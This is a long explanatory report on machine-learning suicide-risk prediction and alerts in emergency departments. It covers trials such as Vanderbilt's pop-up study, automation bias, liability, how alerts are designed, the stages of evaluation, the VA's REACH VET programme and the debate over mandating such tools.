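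Emergency staff had similar views about a model that predicts social needs, such as food or housing. Mazurenko, Hirsh and colleagues interviewed eight emergency clinicians, eight other staff and eight patients for *Acceptance of Automated Social Risk Scoring in the Emergency Department*. The clinicians and staff wanted evidence that flagging patients would lead to help for them. One staff member expected the model to flag more than half of the department's patients, and thought the flags should go to social workers because nurses had too little time.

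The Catalan project's advisers also wanted a clear next step. According to López-Fernández and colleagues, they warned that without an agreed response, alerts would burden clinicians and lose credibility. They also worried about repeated alerts for patients who visit often.

A programme outside hospitals has worked out the next step in more detail. For *Designing a Clinical Decision Support Tool That Leverages Machine Learning*, Haroz, Grubin and colleagues (2021) interviewed nine case managers and supervisors who follow up reports of suicidal behaviour in Native American communities. On the White Mountain Apache reservation, the law requires people to report such behaviour, and a case manager then tries to visit each person reported. The case managers thought of risk as either high or low, so the designers turned the model's probability into a yes-or-no flag, which appears on a mobile device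 when the case manager finishes the visit form. A flag leads to regular wellness checks, which were previously optional, and staff review all high-risk cases every two weeks.

The case managers had not used the model when they gave their views, so the study shows how to design a response but not whether that response works. They also wanted to know why the model flagged someone, but the data system could not easily provide the reasons.

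The designers chose a threshold that favoured specificity, because case managers could use their own judgement to identify people the model missed. This makes sense when the case manager has had a long conversation with the person, but a triage nurse may have no reason to ask about suicide unless the model raises an alert. The Catalan advisers wanted general EDs to favour sensitivity, and psychiatric EDs to favour specificity so that staff would get fewer alerts.

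Emergency clinicians have given less feedback on language models. In *User feedback on the use of a natural language processing application*, Pease, Thompson and colleagues asked ED clinicians about a brief interview that collects language for a suicide risk model, like the one Cohen and colleagues tested. The feedback suggested that the interview was feasible, person-centred and useful. This is encouraging for collecting the model's input, but it doesn't show that clinicians would change a decision because of the model's score.

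### The Vanderbilt trial of pop-ups and icons

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (2025), a randomised trial at Vanderbilt, compared how clinicians responded to an *interruptive alert* (a pop-up they had to answer or dismiss) and to an icon that was easy to ignore.

The trial ran in neurology clinics from August 2022 to February 2023. Not all of these clinics screened every patient for suicide risk, although some of their patients, such as people with Huntington's disease, are at increased risk. When a patient checked in, Vanderbilt's records model estimated the chance of a suicide attempt within 30 days. If it was 2% or more, the record system randomly assigned the visit to one of the two displays. In both groups, an icon appeared in the patient's summary panel. In the pop-up group, a window also opened by itself, while clinicians in the icon group had to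 hover over the icon to see the window. Neurologists had helped design both versions, and the researchers had promoted them through seminars, emails and a training video.

The model flagged 596 of 7,732 visits, or 8%.

| | Pop-up and icon (289 visits) | Icon only (307 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician decided to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Clinician decided to assess and documented it | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |
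| Suicidal thoughts or attempts recorded within 30 days | 0 | 0 |

A year earlier, the same clinics had documented an assessment in 8% of visits by patients with similar predicted risk. With the pop-up, the share of visits with a decision to assess was about 11 times as high. The paper describes this effect as an 18-fold increase, but that figure is an odds ratio.

The pop-up clearly changed what clinicians did. The icon seems to have had no effect, since clinicians documented assessments less often with it than in the previous year. Other differences between the two years could explain the drop. The same clinician could also get the pop-up for some patients and the icon for others, so some may have come to expect a pop-up for high-risk patients and been reassured when none appeared.

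The trial does not show that patients benefited. Deciding to assess a patient helps only if the clinician then does so, the patient discloses something, and effective care follows. In 58 of the 121 visits where a clinician decided to assess after a pop-up, the notes contained no assessment. The trial was also too small to detect an effect on suicide attempts, and neither group had any recorded attempts.

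The flagged patients had an average predicted risk of just over 3%. If the model's probabilities were accurate, about 19 of the 561 patients should have attempted suicide within 30 days, but no attempts were recorded. The assessments can't explain this, because there were no recorded attempts in the icon group either, where clinicians hardly ever did assessments. Either the model greatly overestimated the risk in these clinics, or some attempts never reached Vanderbilt's records.

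The result may not carry over to an ED. The trial's 71 clinicians saw 289 pop-ups over six months, or about four each. If a model flagged 8% of arrivals in our ED, staff would get 16 pop-ups a day, and a triage nurse could easily see four in one shift. The trial therefore can't show whether clinicians would keep responding once pop-ups became routine. The neurologists also saw patients by appointment, with no triage queue.

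In the many EDs that already screen everyone, the alert would have to prompt something else, such as asking again after a negative screen.

Little research addresses alert fatigue from models like these. *Machine Learning Models for Predicting Mental Health Crises in Adolescents*, a 2025 review, found no study of the burden of alerts or of how to set a threshold to suit staff workload. It mentions that hospitals manage sepsis alerts by limiting the number per shift and ranking them by level of danger. With a fixed limit, who else came in that evening could determine whether the woman with abdominal pain is flagged. Ranking also has a drawback if lower-level alerts appear only as icons, because the Vanderbilt clinicians almost never acted on theirs.

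### When the model is wrong

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls commission and omission errors. A commission error is following wrong advice despite contrary evidence, as when a doctor detains a patient solely because of a false flag. An omission error is failing to act because the software gave no prompt, as when a nurse skips the ASQ because no flag appeared.

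*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested 259 clinicians on written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each clinician treated three patients alone and then six with help from a model that estimated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. For conditions that the model had mostly got wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time when working alone and 50% of the time when they saw the model's predictions.

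For another group, the researchers replaced the wrong predictions with a message that the model deferred to the clinician. Accuracy was 55%, so this only partly solved the problem. These clinicians failed to give a needed treatment 42% of the time, compared with 31% when they worked alone. They had all ticked a box confirming that the message did not mean the condition was absent, but some may still have taken it that way.

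Voice models may give no result for many patients. A nurse might find a missing result reassuring, so the display should include an instruction, such as "No result. Ask the screening questions."

Experience only partly protects clinicians from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The researchers had simulated the product and built up its credibility with ten correct suggestions, so a real tool could have a smaller effect.

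It was much smaller in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists. Their accuracy rose by 3% with correct advice and fell by 7% with incorrect advice. If those effects held elsewhere, advice would have to be right more than 70% of the time to improve accuracy. Even at the stricter threshold, fewer than half of the suicide risk flags in our ED would be correct. A flag can be a good reason to ask a question, but a clinician who treated it as a diagnosis would usually be wrong.

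None of these experiments involved suicide risk, and an ED clinician can check a flag by talking to the patient. The absence of a flag is more dangerous because it gives nobody a reason to check. Bentley and colleagues suggest that models could also help clinicians by identifying patients who are very unlikely to attempt suicide. This would appeal to a busy department, but a "low risk" label could discourage a nurse from asking about suicide. It would be safer to show nothing for patients below the threshold and teach staff that unflagged patients may still be at risk.

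### Whether explanations help

Clinicians want reasons for a score, but it is less certain that reasons improve their decisions. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a 2025 study of 76 dermatologists, reported that their average accuracy rose from 79.9% with a model's prediction alone to 82.7% with an explanation as well. With explanations, 34 dermatologists became more accurate, 20 became less accurate and 22 did not change.

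Two reviews from 2026 are less encouraging. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* mentions two studies in which clinicians' reliance on AI stayed the same despite added explanations or better integration of the AI into their work.

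An explanation is probably most useful when the clinician can check it. A dermatologist can look at the part of a mole that the software highlights. For suicide risk, an explanation like "frequent ED visits" fits so many patients that it won't help a clinician spot a mistake. "Overdose recorded in 2019" is better, because a nurse can ask the patient about it and may learn that it was an accidental double dose of painkillers.

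The reasons displayed with a result can also mislead doctors. The model has learned only which factors tend to go together with suicide attempts, and Bentley and colleagues warn against reading those factors as causes. If the display lists missed appointments, a doctor may still assume that rebooking them will reduce the patient's risk.

Clinicians should also be able to reject a flag in no more clicks than it takes to accept one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people working with AI suggestions on an annotation task were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

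### Liability for ignoring a flag, and for following one

A malpractice case generally depends on whether the clinician acted as a reasonable clinician would have. A flag complicates this by recording that the hospital's software had identified the patient as possibly depressed or distressed.

If the woman with abdominal pain goes home after staff dismiss a flag, and later kills herself, her family's lawyer could point out that nobody asked her four short questions. The model's low PPV would be a poor excuse for not asking, but a better defence for a doctor who asked, found no sign of danger and let her go home. About 99 of every 100 patients flagged as at risk of a suicide attempt would not make one within 30 days. Spittal and colleagues also found too little evidence to change clinical guidelines on risk assessment, so the doctor could argue that accepted practice does not require admitting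 someone because of a score.

An experiment published in 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested how people judge doctors who accept or reject AI advice. Participants, including German physicians and laypeople, read about a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy. The software had recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected that advice. As the title indicates, following the advice can reduce a doctor's liability. That may worry doctors who override flags, but the participants were not deciding a real case. Advice to give a particular dose is also much more specific than a prompt to ask about suicide.

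Doctors also take a legal risk if they let the software replace an examination. A score alone would be weak justification for detaining a patient who denied suicidal thoughts and showed no other sign of danger. The lack of a flag would also be a weak defense for skipping an assessment when the patient had said something worrying.

The hospital and the developer could also be sued. One physician interviewed by Mazurenko and colleagues wondered whether patients would sue the hospital, the programmer, the clinician or all of them, and said there were no rules for this yet. Uncertainty about liability may harm patients if worried doctors send more of them for emergency evaluation or admission.

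Before its trial, the Vanderbilt team met with the medical centre's legal office to avoid creating unintended liability for clinicians. A hospital planning a similar alert should put in writing who must respond to a flag, by when, and what counts as an adequate response. It should require only what staff have time to do, because a lawyer could use any missed step as evidence. If a patient from one of the 58 Vanderbilt visits without a documented assessment had died, the record would have shown a warning and a decision to assess, but no assessment.

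### An alert for the woman with abdominal pain

Suppose our ED does not screen everyone but runs a records model at check-in. The model gives the woman a 1.2% chance of attempting suicide within 30 days, four times the department's average. Her record includes an overdose in 2019, and she stopped collecting her antidepressants four months ago. When the triage nurse opens her form, a pop-up could show this:

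| Part of the alert | Text |
|---|---|
| Next step | Ask the four ASQ questions before she leaves. Ask visitors to step out first. |
| Reasons | Overdose recorded in 2019. No antidepressants collected for four months. Third visit for abdominal pain this year. |
| Estimated risk | About 12 in 1,000 patients with this score attempt suicide within 30 days. The average here is 3 in 1,000. |
| Limits | Records from other hospitals are missing. This is not a diagnosis. |
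| Response buttons | Asked, all no / Asked, at least one yes / Ask later / Not appropriate |

The next step comes first because a busy nurse may not read any further. The risk appears as a number of patients, with the average for comparison. "Four times the average risk" would be accurate, but on its own it could make an attempt sound likely, when 988 of every 1,000 such patients will not make one. The Catalan team similarly plans to show absolute and relative risk, comparing each patient with others of the same age and sex.

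The alert has no red "high risk" label that a visitor could read over the nurse's shoulder. It also doesn't recommend admission or constant observation, because those decisions depend on what the woman says.

The patient's husband is with her and there is a queue, so the nurse presses "Ask later". The pop-up closes, then opens again when the doctor starts the discharge form. An icon would distract the doctor less, but the Vanderbilt results suggest that the doctor would probably miss it.

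The doctor asks the husband to wait outside, tells the patient that something in her records prompted some questions, and then asks them. One patient in Mazurenko and colleagues' study wanted this openness, and objected to staff secretly using a prediction and then arriving with questions. The doctor doesn't have to mention the risk score. The Catalan advisers disagreed about whether to share scores with patients, because some might think their risk could not change.

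If the woman says she has felt that her family would be better off without her, the doctor presses "Asked, at least one yes". This notifies the clinician who does the brief safety assessment, and the woman's care then depends on that assessment instead of the score. If she answers no to all four questions, the doctor records her answers and decides from the conversation whether anything else is worrying. The alert should then stay closed for the rest of the visit, even though her score is 1.2%. If she comes back in two months with the same score, the alert should open again, because her answers may have changed.

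## Testing a model in a working emergency department

Nobody knows whether an alert like this would help the woman with abdominal pain. To find out, a hospital would have to test the model, the display and the staff's response together, on its own patients. Several cheaper tests usually come first, and each can rule out a model before it affects anyone's care.

### Six stages of testing

| Stage | Question it answers | What it can't show | Reporting standard |
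|---|---|---|---|
| Later data from the same site | Does the model stay accurate after the period it was trained on? | Whether it works elsewhere | TRIPOD+AI |
| Another site | Does it work with other patients, staff and record systems? | Whether the right data arrive in time | TRIPOD+AI |
| Silent running | Is it accurate on live data, before the deadline? | What clinicians will do with the result | TRIPOD+AI |
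| Small live trial | Do staff use it, and what goes wrong? | Whether patients benefit | DECIDE-AI |
| Randomised trial | Do patients do better with it than without it? | Whether the benefit lasts or carries over to other hospitals | CONSORT-AI |
| Monitoring | Is it still accurate, and do staff still use it? | Whether patients still benefit | No specific standard |

The standards are checklists of what a paper should report. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is for studies that develop or test a prediction model. Researchers should report who took part, how they defined the outcome and how they handled missing data. DECIDE-AI is for the first small-scale use in live care, so researchers should also report how staff used the software, what errors occurred and whether the developers changed anything partway through. CONSORT-AI extends an older checklist for randomised trials. Its items include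 which version of the software the researchers tested and how they dealt with poor or missing inputs.

None of these checklists sets a minimum accuracy, so a paper can follow one completely and still describe a useless model. A careful reader should be able to recognize this from what the paper reports.

### How far most models get

Most published models stop at the first stage or never reach it. Of the 46 papers in the August 2026 survey by Srirag and colleagues, 24 relied on past records, 21 used simulated or synthetic data, and only one collected its data alongside live care. The system closest to deployment was a diagnostic one on an online consultation platform, which the survey did not count as emergency care. Only five papers dealt with triage, and 19 described methods that might transfer to an ED but that nobody had tested there. The survey covers language processing, so it leaves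 out risk models that use only coded records, a few of which have reached later stages.

Offline tests can also disagree with each other. Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, evaluated two tools that use a language model to question patients and assign a triage level. Two critical care clinicians gave the better tool's answers to 40 written cases an average rating of 5.75 out of 6. On 10,030 past ED cases, the same tool chose the correct level out of five only 57% of the time. It rated two-thirds of the most urgent patients as less urgent than they were, nearly always by one level.

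Neither test involved patients in a waiting room. A hospital that saw only the clinicians' ratings might have thought the tool was almost ready.

### CARES: three million past visits

CARES, the Catalan project, has far more data than most. López-Fernández and colleagues are using 2,982,736 ED visits by 603,098 people between 2014 and 2019. They left out visits for self-harm or suicidal thoughts, because the alert is meant for patients who come in with something else. The models will estimate the chance of non-fatal self-harm and, separately, of suicide within one, six and 12 months of discharge.

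The most recent 20% of visits form the test set, which the team will not use until it has finalized the models and thresholds. The same person can have an earlier visit in the training data and a later one in the test data. Such overlap greatly inflated the accuracy of voice models, but it is more defensible here because a model in live use would also score returning patients. The team will repeat the analysis with one randomly chosen visit per person to measure the overlap's effect.

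Because diagnosis codes miss so much self-harm, the researchers also count poisonings and wrist or forearm wounds with no recorded cause, and add confirmed episodes from a regional suicide prevention register. This should find more real cases, but it will also label some accidents as self-harm.

The protocol describes the models' inputs as information from the 12 months before the visit, but its rules against leakage allow data recorded up to discharge. If the models use the diagnosis from the visit itself, their test results will not show how well they would work at triage.

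The team is designing the alerts with an advisory group that first met in December 2024 and includes clinicians, people with lived experience, carers and suicide prevention associations. The group will help decide who receives an alert, what that person must do and how to protect vulnerable patients, such as people in police custody. Some members wanted predictions covering the next week, but the shortest period planned is a month.

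The prototype will be a separate web application that doesn't need a connection to hospital records. Hospitals with poor computer systems can therefore try it, but clinicians may have to type in the patient's data, which would undermine the main advantage of a records model. If typing took one minute per patient, it would take three times as long as asking the four ASQ questions. The advisers warned that a pilot would need extra staff, and the researchers plan to look for a shorter set of inputs that predicts almost as well.

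CARES received its funding in March 2023. In May 2026 the team was still developing its first models, and it expects to publish the main results in spring 2027. The project will end with a proof of concept tested in artificial conditions. It will not send alerts about real ED patients, or measure whether the software improves detection, clinicians' decisions or patients' outcomes. CARES will have completed only the first stage, on data more than seven years old, unless the team adds a test on another dataset, as the advisers suggested.

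### Silent running at Vanderbilt

From June 2019 to April 2020, Walsh and colleagues ran their suicide risk model at Vanderbilt without showing clinicians the scores. Whenever an adult registered at an ED, an inpatient ward or a surgical unit, the software calculated a score from the patient's past five years of records. It made 115,905 predictions, about 392 a day, for 77,973 patients.

In development, the model's AUC had been 0.90. The live results were lower and varied a lot by setting:

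| Setting | AUC for suicide attempts | AUC for suicidal thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole medical centre | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Emergency department | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Adult hospital | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Psychiatric care | 0.54 | 0.63 |

Part of the drop probably occurred because the model was developed on data from people with known suicide attempts and adults with no history of one. Telling these groups apart is easier than ranking every patient who arrives. A hospital that relied on the figure for the whole medical centre would overestimate how well the model performs in its ED.

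The ED figure is also less certain than its published confidence interval of 0.699 to 0.700 suggests. That interval seems to reflect how the results changed when the researchers required longer medical records. Only 85 people across all the settings had a recorded attempt, so chance alone could have moved the ED figure by much more than 0.001.

The silent run also exposed a problem with *calibration*, which is how well predicted probabilities match what happens. About one in five people in the development data had attempted suicide, compared with one in 900 visits in the live data. A model trained on the first group is likely to give probabilities that are wrong for the second. The researchers used the first five months of live results to fit a simple formula that corrects each predicted probability. In the next five months, the corrected probabilities matched the outcomes much better. Like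 a new threshold, this correction can't improve the AUC.

Hospitals can also use this stage to compare a model with their own staff. epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025) summarises such a test in six New York EDs of the Mount Sinai Health System. Triage nurses predicted whether each patient would need admission, and the researchers compared their predictions with a model's over 46,912 visits. The model was right 85.4% of the time and the nurses 81.6%. In a similar study of suicide risk, nurses could record how worried they are about each patient before anyone sees the model's scores.

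The Vanderbilt study followed STROBE, a general checklist for observational studies, because TRIPOD+AI did not exist yet. The hospital later tested the model in a randomised trial, but in neurology clinics rather than its ED.

### An accurate tool that few staff used

Leiden University Medical Center in the Netherlands put a model into live use in its ED, but to predict hospital admission rather than detect depression or distress. The model first estimated each patient's chance of admission shortly after arrival, then updated it every five minutes. Doctors and nurses helped design its dashboard, and the hospital ran a training campaign. The dashboard showed only probabilities, with no recommended action, because clinicians had not wanted extra decision rules.

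Over four months, the predictions stayed accurate and well calibrated. But of the 25 staff who answered a survey, about half rarely used the tool and 17% never did. With so few responses, the true figures could be quite different, and staff with no interest in the tool may not have replied.

One reason was that staff had to open the dashboard separately from the patient record at the start of every shift. A bigger problem was that a high probability of admission didn't lead to any action. Nurses could see that a patient would need a bed, but they had no authority to admit anyone. Doctors had the authority, but often waited for test results or a specialist's agreement. No central coordinator could reserve a bed, and the wards were often short of space.

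The share of patients who stayed longer than four hours rose from 19.8% before the tool to 26.1% while it was running. The tool probably did not cause the increase, since few people used it and the mix of patients had changed. An adjusted analysis found no significant link. If the share had fallen instead, the hospital could easily have wrongly credited the tool.

A nurse can act on a prompt to ask about suicide without anyone's permission, which was not true of the Leiden dashboard. Arranging an assessment afterwards is harder. If the woman with abdominal pain says yes at three in the morning and no trained clinician is available to assess her, the department has the same problem as Leiden. A small live trial should therefore cover nights and weekends, and record how many flags led to a question, how many positive answers led to an assessment, and how long each step took.

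### How many patients a trial needs

A randomised trial is the most reliable way to learn whether patients benefit, but the outcomes that matter most are rare. For a trial that compares two equal groups, a standard formula gives the number of patients:

Patients per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ is the share of patients who have the outcome under usual care, and p₂ is the share who have it when the alert is used. The constant 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size and a 5% risk of finding a difference by chance when none exists.

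Suppose our ED uses the model with 80% sensitivity and specificity, which flags 40 patients a day. About 1.2% of these patients will attempt suicide within 30 days. Suppose also that the response to a flag prevents 17% of attempts, as Ross and colleagues assumed for a safety plan with follow-up calls. The trial randomly shows half of the flags to staff and hides the rest.

The table compares this trial with two others. The first uses the same model and the same 17% reduction but measures suicide deaths. The second randomises all arrivals and measures only how often staff detect suicide risk. Its target is the increase from 2.9% to 5.7% that López-Fernández and colleagues cite from a study of universal screening at eight hospitals.

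| Outcome | Usual care | With the alert | Patients needed in total | Time in our ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff detect suicide risk | 2.9% | 5.7% | 1,640 arrivals | 8 days |
| Suicide attempt within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.0% | 82,000 flagged patients | 5½ years |
| Suicide within 30 days | 0.047% | 0.039% | 2.1 million flagged patients | 140 years |

A single hospital can therefore test whether an alert improves detection, but not whether it prevents deaths. Ten departments of this size could complete the trial on suicide attempts in under seven months if every visit were by a different patient.

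In practice they would probably need longer. A nurse who gets a pop-up for some patients may start asking others about suicide too, which makes the two groups more alike. To avoid this, researchers can randomise whole departments, but patients in the same department resemble each other, so each one adds less information. The required number grows by this factor:

1 + (patients per department − 1) × ICC

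The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how similar patients in the same department are. With 8,200 patients per department, even an ICC of 0.0001 would increase the number of departments needed by 82%, from ten to about 18.

### Consent, and care that changes the outcome

Researchers normally ask people for consent before including them in a trial. To do so here, they would have to tell the woman with abdominal pain that the study is about suicide risk. She might then mention thoughts she would have kept to herself, or become more guarded. Either way, the trial would no longer measure only the effect of a nurse responding to an alert. Some patients, like the severely injured people whom PREVIA's developers excluded, are also too ill, intoxicated or distressed to consent. These patients may be at higher risk than those who can.

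An ethics committee can waive individual consent, as Vanderbilt's did for the silent run because asking every patient in a health system was not feasible. The case for a waiver is also fairly strong if the alert only prompts a short question that many hospitals already ask everyone. It would be much weaker for a trial in which a score could lead to constant observation.

Good care also changes the outcome the model predicts, which makes the model difficult to test. Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients, 12 of whom would attempt suicide without help. If staff respond so well that only two do, the measured PPV falls from 1.2% to 0.2%. Someone who looked only at accuracy might then switch off a model that was helping to prevent suicide attempts. If developers retrained the model on these data, it could learn to treat the warning signs as harmless, because most patients who had them came to no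 harm.

Walsh and colleagues suggest that treatment may be one reason their model performed poorly in psychiatric care, where staff are likely to address suicide risk. They recommend that future models include the interventions a patient could receive. This requires records of what staff did after each flag, and hospitals often don't have them.

Hiding a random share of flags, as in our example, solves the problem because outcomes for those patients show what happens when nobody responds to a flag. Some clinicians will object to hiding a warning about a patient who may die, but these patients still get usual care, and nobody knows before the trial whether the alert does more good than harm.

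### REACH VET: a live programme without a randomised trial

The best-studied suicide risk model in use is part of REACH VET, a programme run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The programme started nationally in early 2017 and had flagged more than 130,000 veterans by late 2025. It doesn't run in EDs. Once a month, the software scores everyone who has used VA health care in the past two years and lists the 0.1% with the highest risk scores at each facility. A coordinator passes each name to a clinician who knows the patient. The clinician reviews the patient's care, contacts them and offers help such as a safety plan.

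The first model used 61 items from the medical record, including recent suicide attempts, ED visits, diagnoses and medication. Matthew Miller, who leads the VA's suicide prevention work, told Government Executive (*Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk*, 2025) that staff have no script when they call veterans, but openly tell them they have been identified as at higher risk.

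Staff took several years to adopt the programme fully. McCarthy's slides in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention* show that clinicians reviewed the care of 46% of flagged patients in March 2017, 88% in December 2018 and 99% in September 2021.

The VA did not randomise anyone, and comparing patients before and after a flag could not alone show whether the programme helped. The model tends to flag people at their worst, often just after an attempt, and many would have improved anyway. In *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) therefore also studied patients who fell just below the threshold, and applied the model to records from 2014 and 2015, before the programme began. The table shows how the share of patients with a documented suicide attempt changed between the six months before a flag and the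 six months after.

| Period | Top 0.1% | Just below (top 0.3% to 0.1%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme running, 2017–2018 | −10 points | −4 points | −6 points |
| Before the programme, 2014–2015 | −7 points | −3 points | −4 points |

Attempts in the top group fell by seven percentage points even without the programme, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have been very misleading. Subtracting the lower row's difference from the upper row's leaves a reduction of two points. Adjusting for age and sex increased this to five points, the figure that supporters usually quote, as "5%". Such an adjustment seldom changes a result this much, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

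The programme was also associated with more new safety plans, fewer missed appointments, and slightly fewer psychiatric admissions and ED visits. The true effects could be larger, because in the first months many flagged patients got no review or call.

The evaluation found no effect on deaths, and neither did a longer one, *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025), which followed patients for up to two years. At two years, the estimated suicide rate was 8% lower with the programme, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 32% lower to 24% higher. The result is therefore consistent with either a useful benefit or a moderate harm. Dent and colleagues had about 250,000 patients, and estimate that they would have needed about 1.4 million to detect a 10% difference over a year.

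### Criticisms of REACH VET, and version 2.0

The most basic criticism is that the programme misses almost everyone who dies by suicide. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction*, recalculated the scores for five months in 2018. In an average month, the model flagged 6,276 of about 6.3 million patients. It flagged only three or four of the 179 who died by suicide, a sensitivity of 1.9% and a PPV of 0.05%. For suicide attempts and deaths combined, the PPV was 5.2%.

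The model does identify a higher-risk group, since the suicide rate among flagged patients was 19 times the rate among everyone else. The PPV for attempts and deaths combined is also a fairer basis for judging a programme that offers safety plans and phone calls, because preventing an attempt is worthwhile too.

Ronald Kessler, a Harvard researcher who helped develop the model, thinks the VA could use the same money better. He told Government Executive that a different model, applied to recently hospitalised patients, would reach three times as many of the people who die by suicide. Some coordinators told the same outlet that large caseloads and small teams made it hard to follow up with veterans who didn't respond. The programme also can't reach people outside VA care. About half of the veterans who died by suicide in 2022 had used neither VA health care nor VA benefits.

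*Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) describes a 2024 investigation by the news organisation The Fuller Project, which found that the model gave extra weight to being "divorced and male" or "widowed and male" but to no similar group of women. The model also left out military sexual trauma, which one in three women veterans report to their VA clinicians, and violence by a partner.

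REACH VET 2.0, which the VA introduced in June 2025, includes both of these risk factors and no longer uses race or ethnicity. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*, the developers used records of more than seven million veterans and 650 predictors, and the new model finds more cases and performs equitably across demographic groups. Both evaluations of patient outcomes cover only the first model, so they don't show whether the new one prevents more attempts.

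An ED can learn from how the VA organised its response, with a named coordinator and a record of each step, but it can't assume the same results. VA clinicians have weeks to reach a patient they may already know, while ED staff have a few hours with a patient they don't know.

### Monitoring for drift

*Drift* is a change in a model's accuracy or calibration after it goes into use. It can happen when a nearby psychiatric unit closes and different patients come to the ED, when staff start recording something in a new way, or when the coding system changes. In Vanderbilt's earlier records, which used ICD-9 codes, only 58% of the suicide attempt codes that researchers checked reflected a real attempt, compared with over 90% under its successor, ICD-10. A model trained on the old codes would have learned from many false cases.

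REACH VET ran for about eight years with weights that its developers had set in 2017. In the original tests, patients in the top 0.1% of predicted risk died by suicide at 30 times the rate of all patients. Harris and colleagues found that the figure for 2018 was 19 times. The drop could be drift, but it could also be chance, because the confidence interval for the later figure runs from 12 to 31. Version 2.0's training data were also old, at about six years by the time it went live. They came from 2016 to 2019, and for most of that period the first version was already influencing patients' care.

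A hospital can notice some problems with a model within days. If our ED's model normally flags 40 patients a day and suddenly flags 70, or if a medication field arrives empty, something has probably gone wrong with the data. A fall in accuracy takes much longer to detect. The ED expects about 18 suicide attempts a month among recent patients, but the number could range from 10 to 27 by chance alone. Staff would need many months of outcomes to distinguish a moderate fall in accuracy from random variation.

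The hospital should therefore decide before launch who checks these figures, how often, and what result would mean recalibrating the model or turning it off. It should also keep counting how many flags staff act on, because an accurate model is no use if staff have started dismissing every flag.

### Whether EDs should have to use these models

In May 2026, psychiatry residents in the United States held a national debate on whether accrediting bodies should require AI for suicide risk assessment in emergency departments. Under such a requirement, hospitals that refused could lose their accreditation. The Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, already requires them to use a validated tool to screen patients treated for behavioural health conditions.

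Supporters argued that clinicians are poor at predicting suicide attempts. Psychiatric Times cites a 2025 study of nearly 90,000 patients in which clinicians' estimates of suicide attempt risk had an AUC of only 0.60 in the ED, the lowest of any setting. Adding a model that used medical records raised the AUC to 0.76. Supporters also said that doctors often don't read the whole record, so software would only do what doctors are already required to do. They argued that a mandate would push hospitals to replace outdated record systems, and that auditors can find and correct a model's errors more easily than an individual doctor's.

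The AUC comparison is a little unfair to clinicians, because patients they consider high-risk get more help, which may prevent the suicide attempt they expected.

Opponents replied that the evidence is too weak for a requirement. They cited an analysis of 23 earlier reviews of AI suicide prediction, of which only 4% met a high standard of rigour. They noted that if 1% of patients were at risk, even a model with 90% sensitivity and specificity would be right about only 8.3% of the patients it flagged. They also warned that false alarms would be frequent and that clinicians would take on legal risk each time they dismissed one. They added that REACH VET's results come from outpatient care with organised follow-up.

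The opponents' warning that AI can "hallucinate" up to 94% of the time doesn't apply to most of these models. That figure comes from a test of how AI search engines cite news articles. A records model that outputs a probability doesn't write text, though it can still be wrong.

Supporters relied on REACH VET's reduction in suicide attempts, and the article does not mention the later finding on deaths. The opponents have the stronger case for now, even without that finding. They proposed that researchers first run randomised trials in EDs to see whether the models reduce attempts or deaths. A mandate would make those trials much harder because every accredited hospital would have to use a model, leaving none for comparison.
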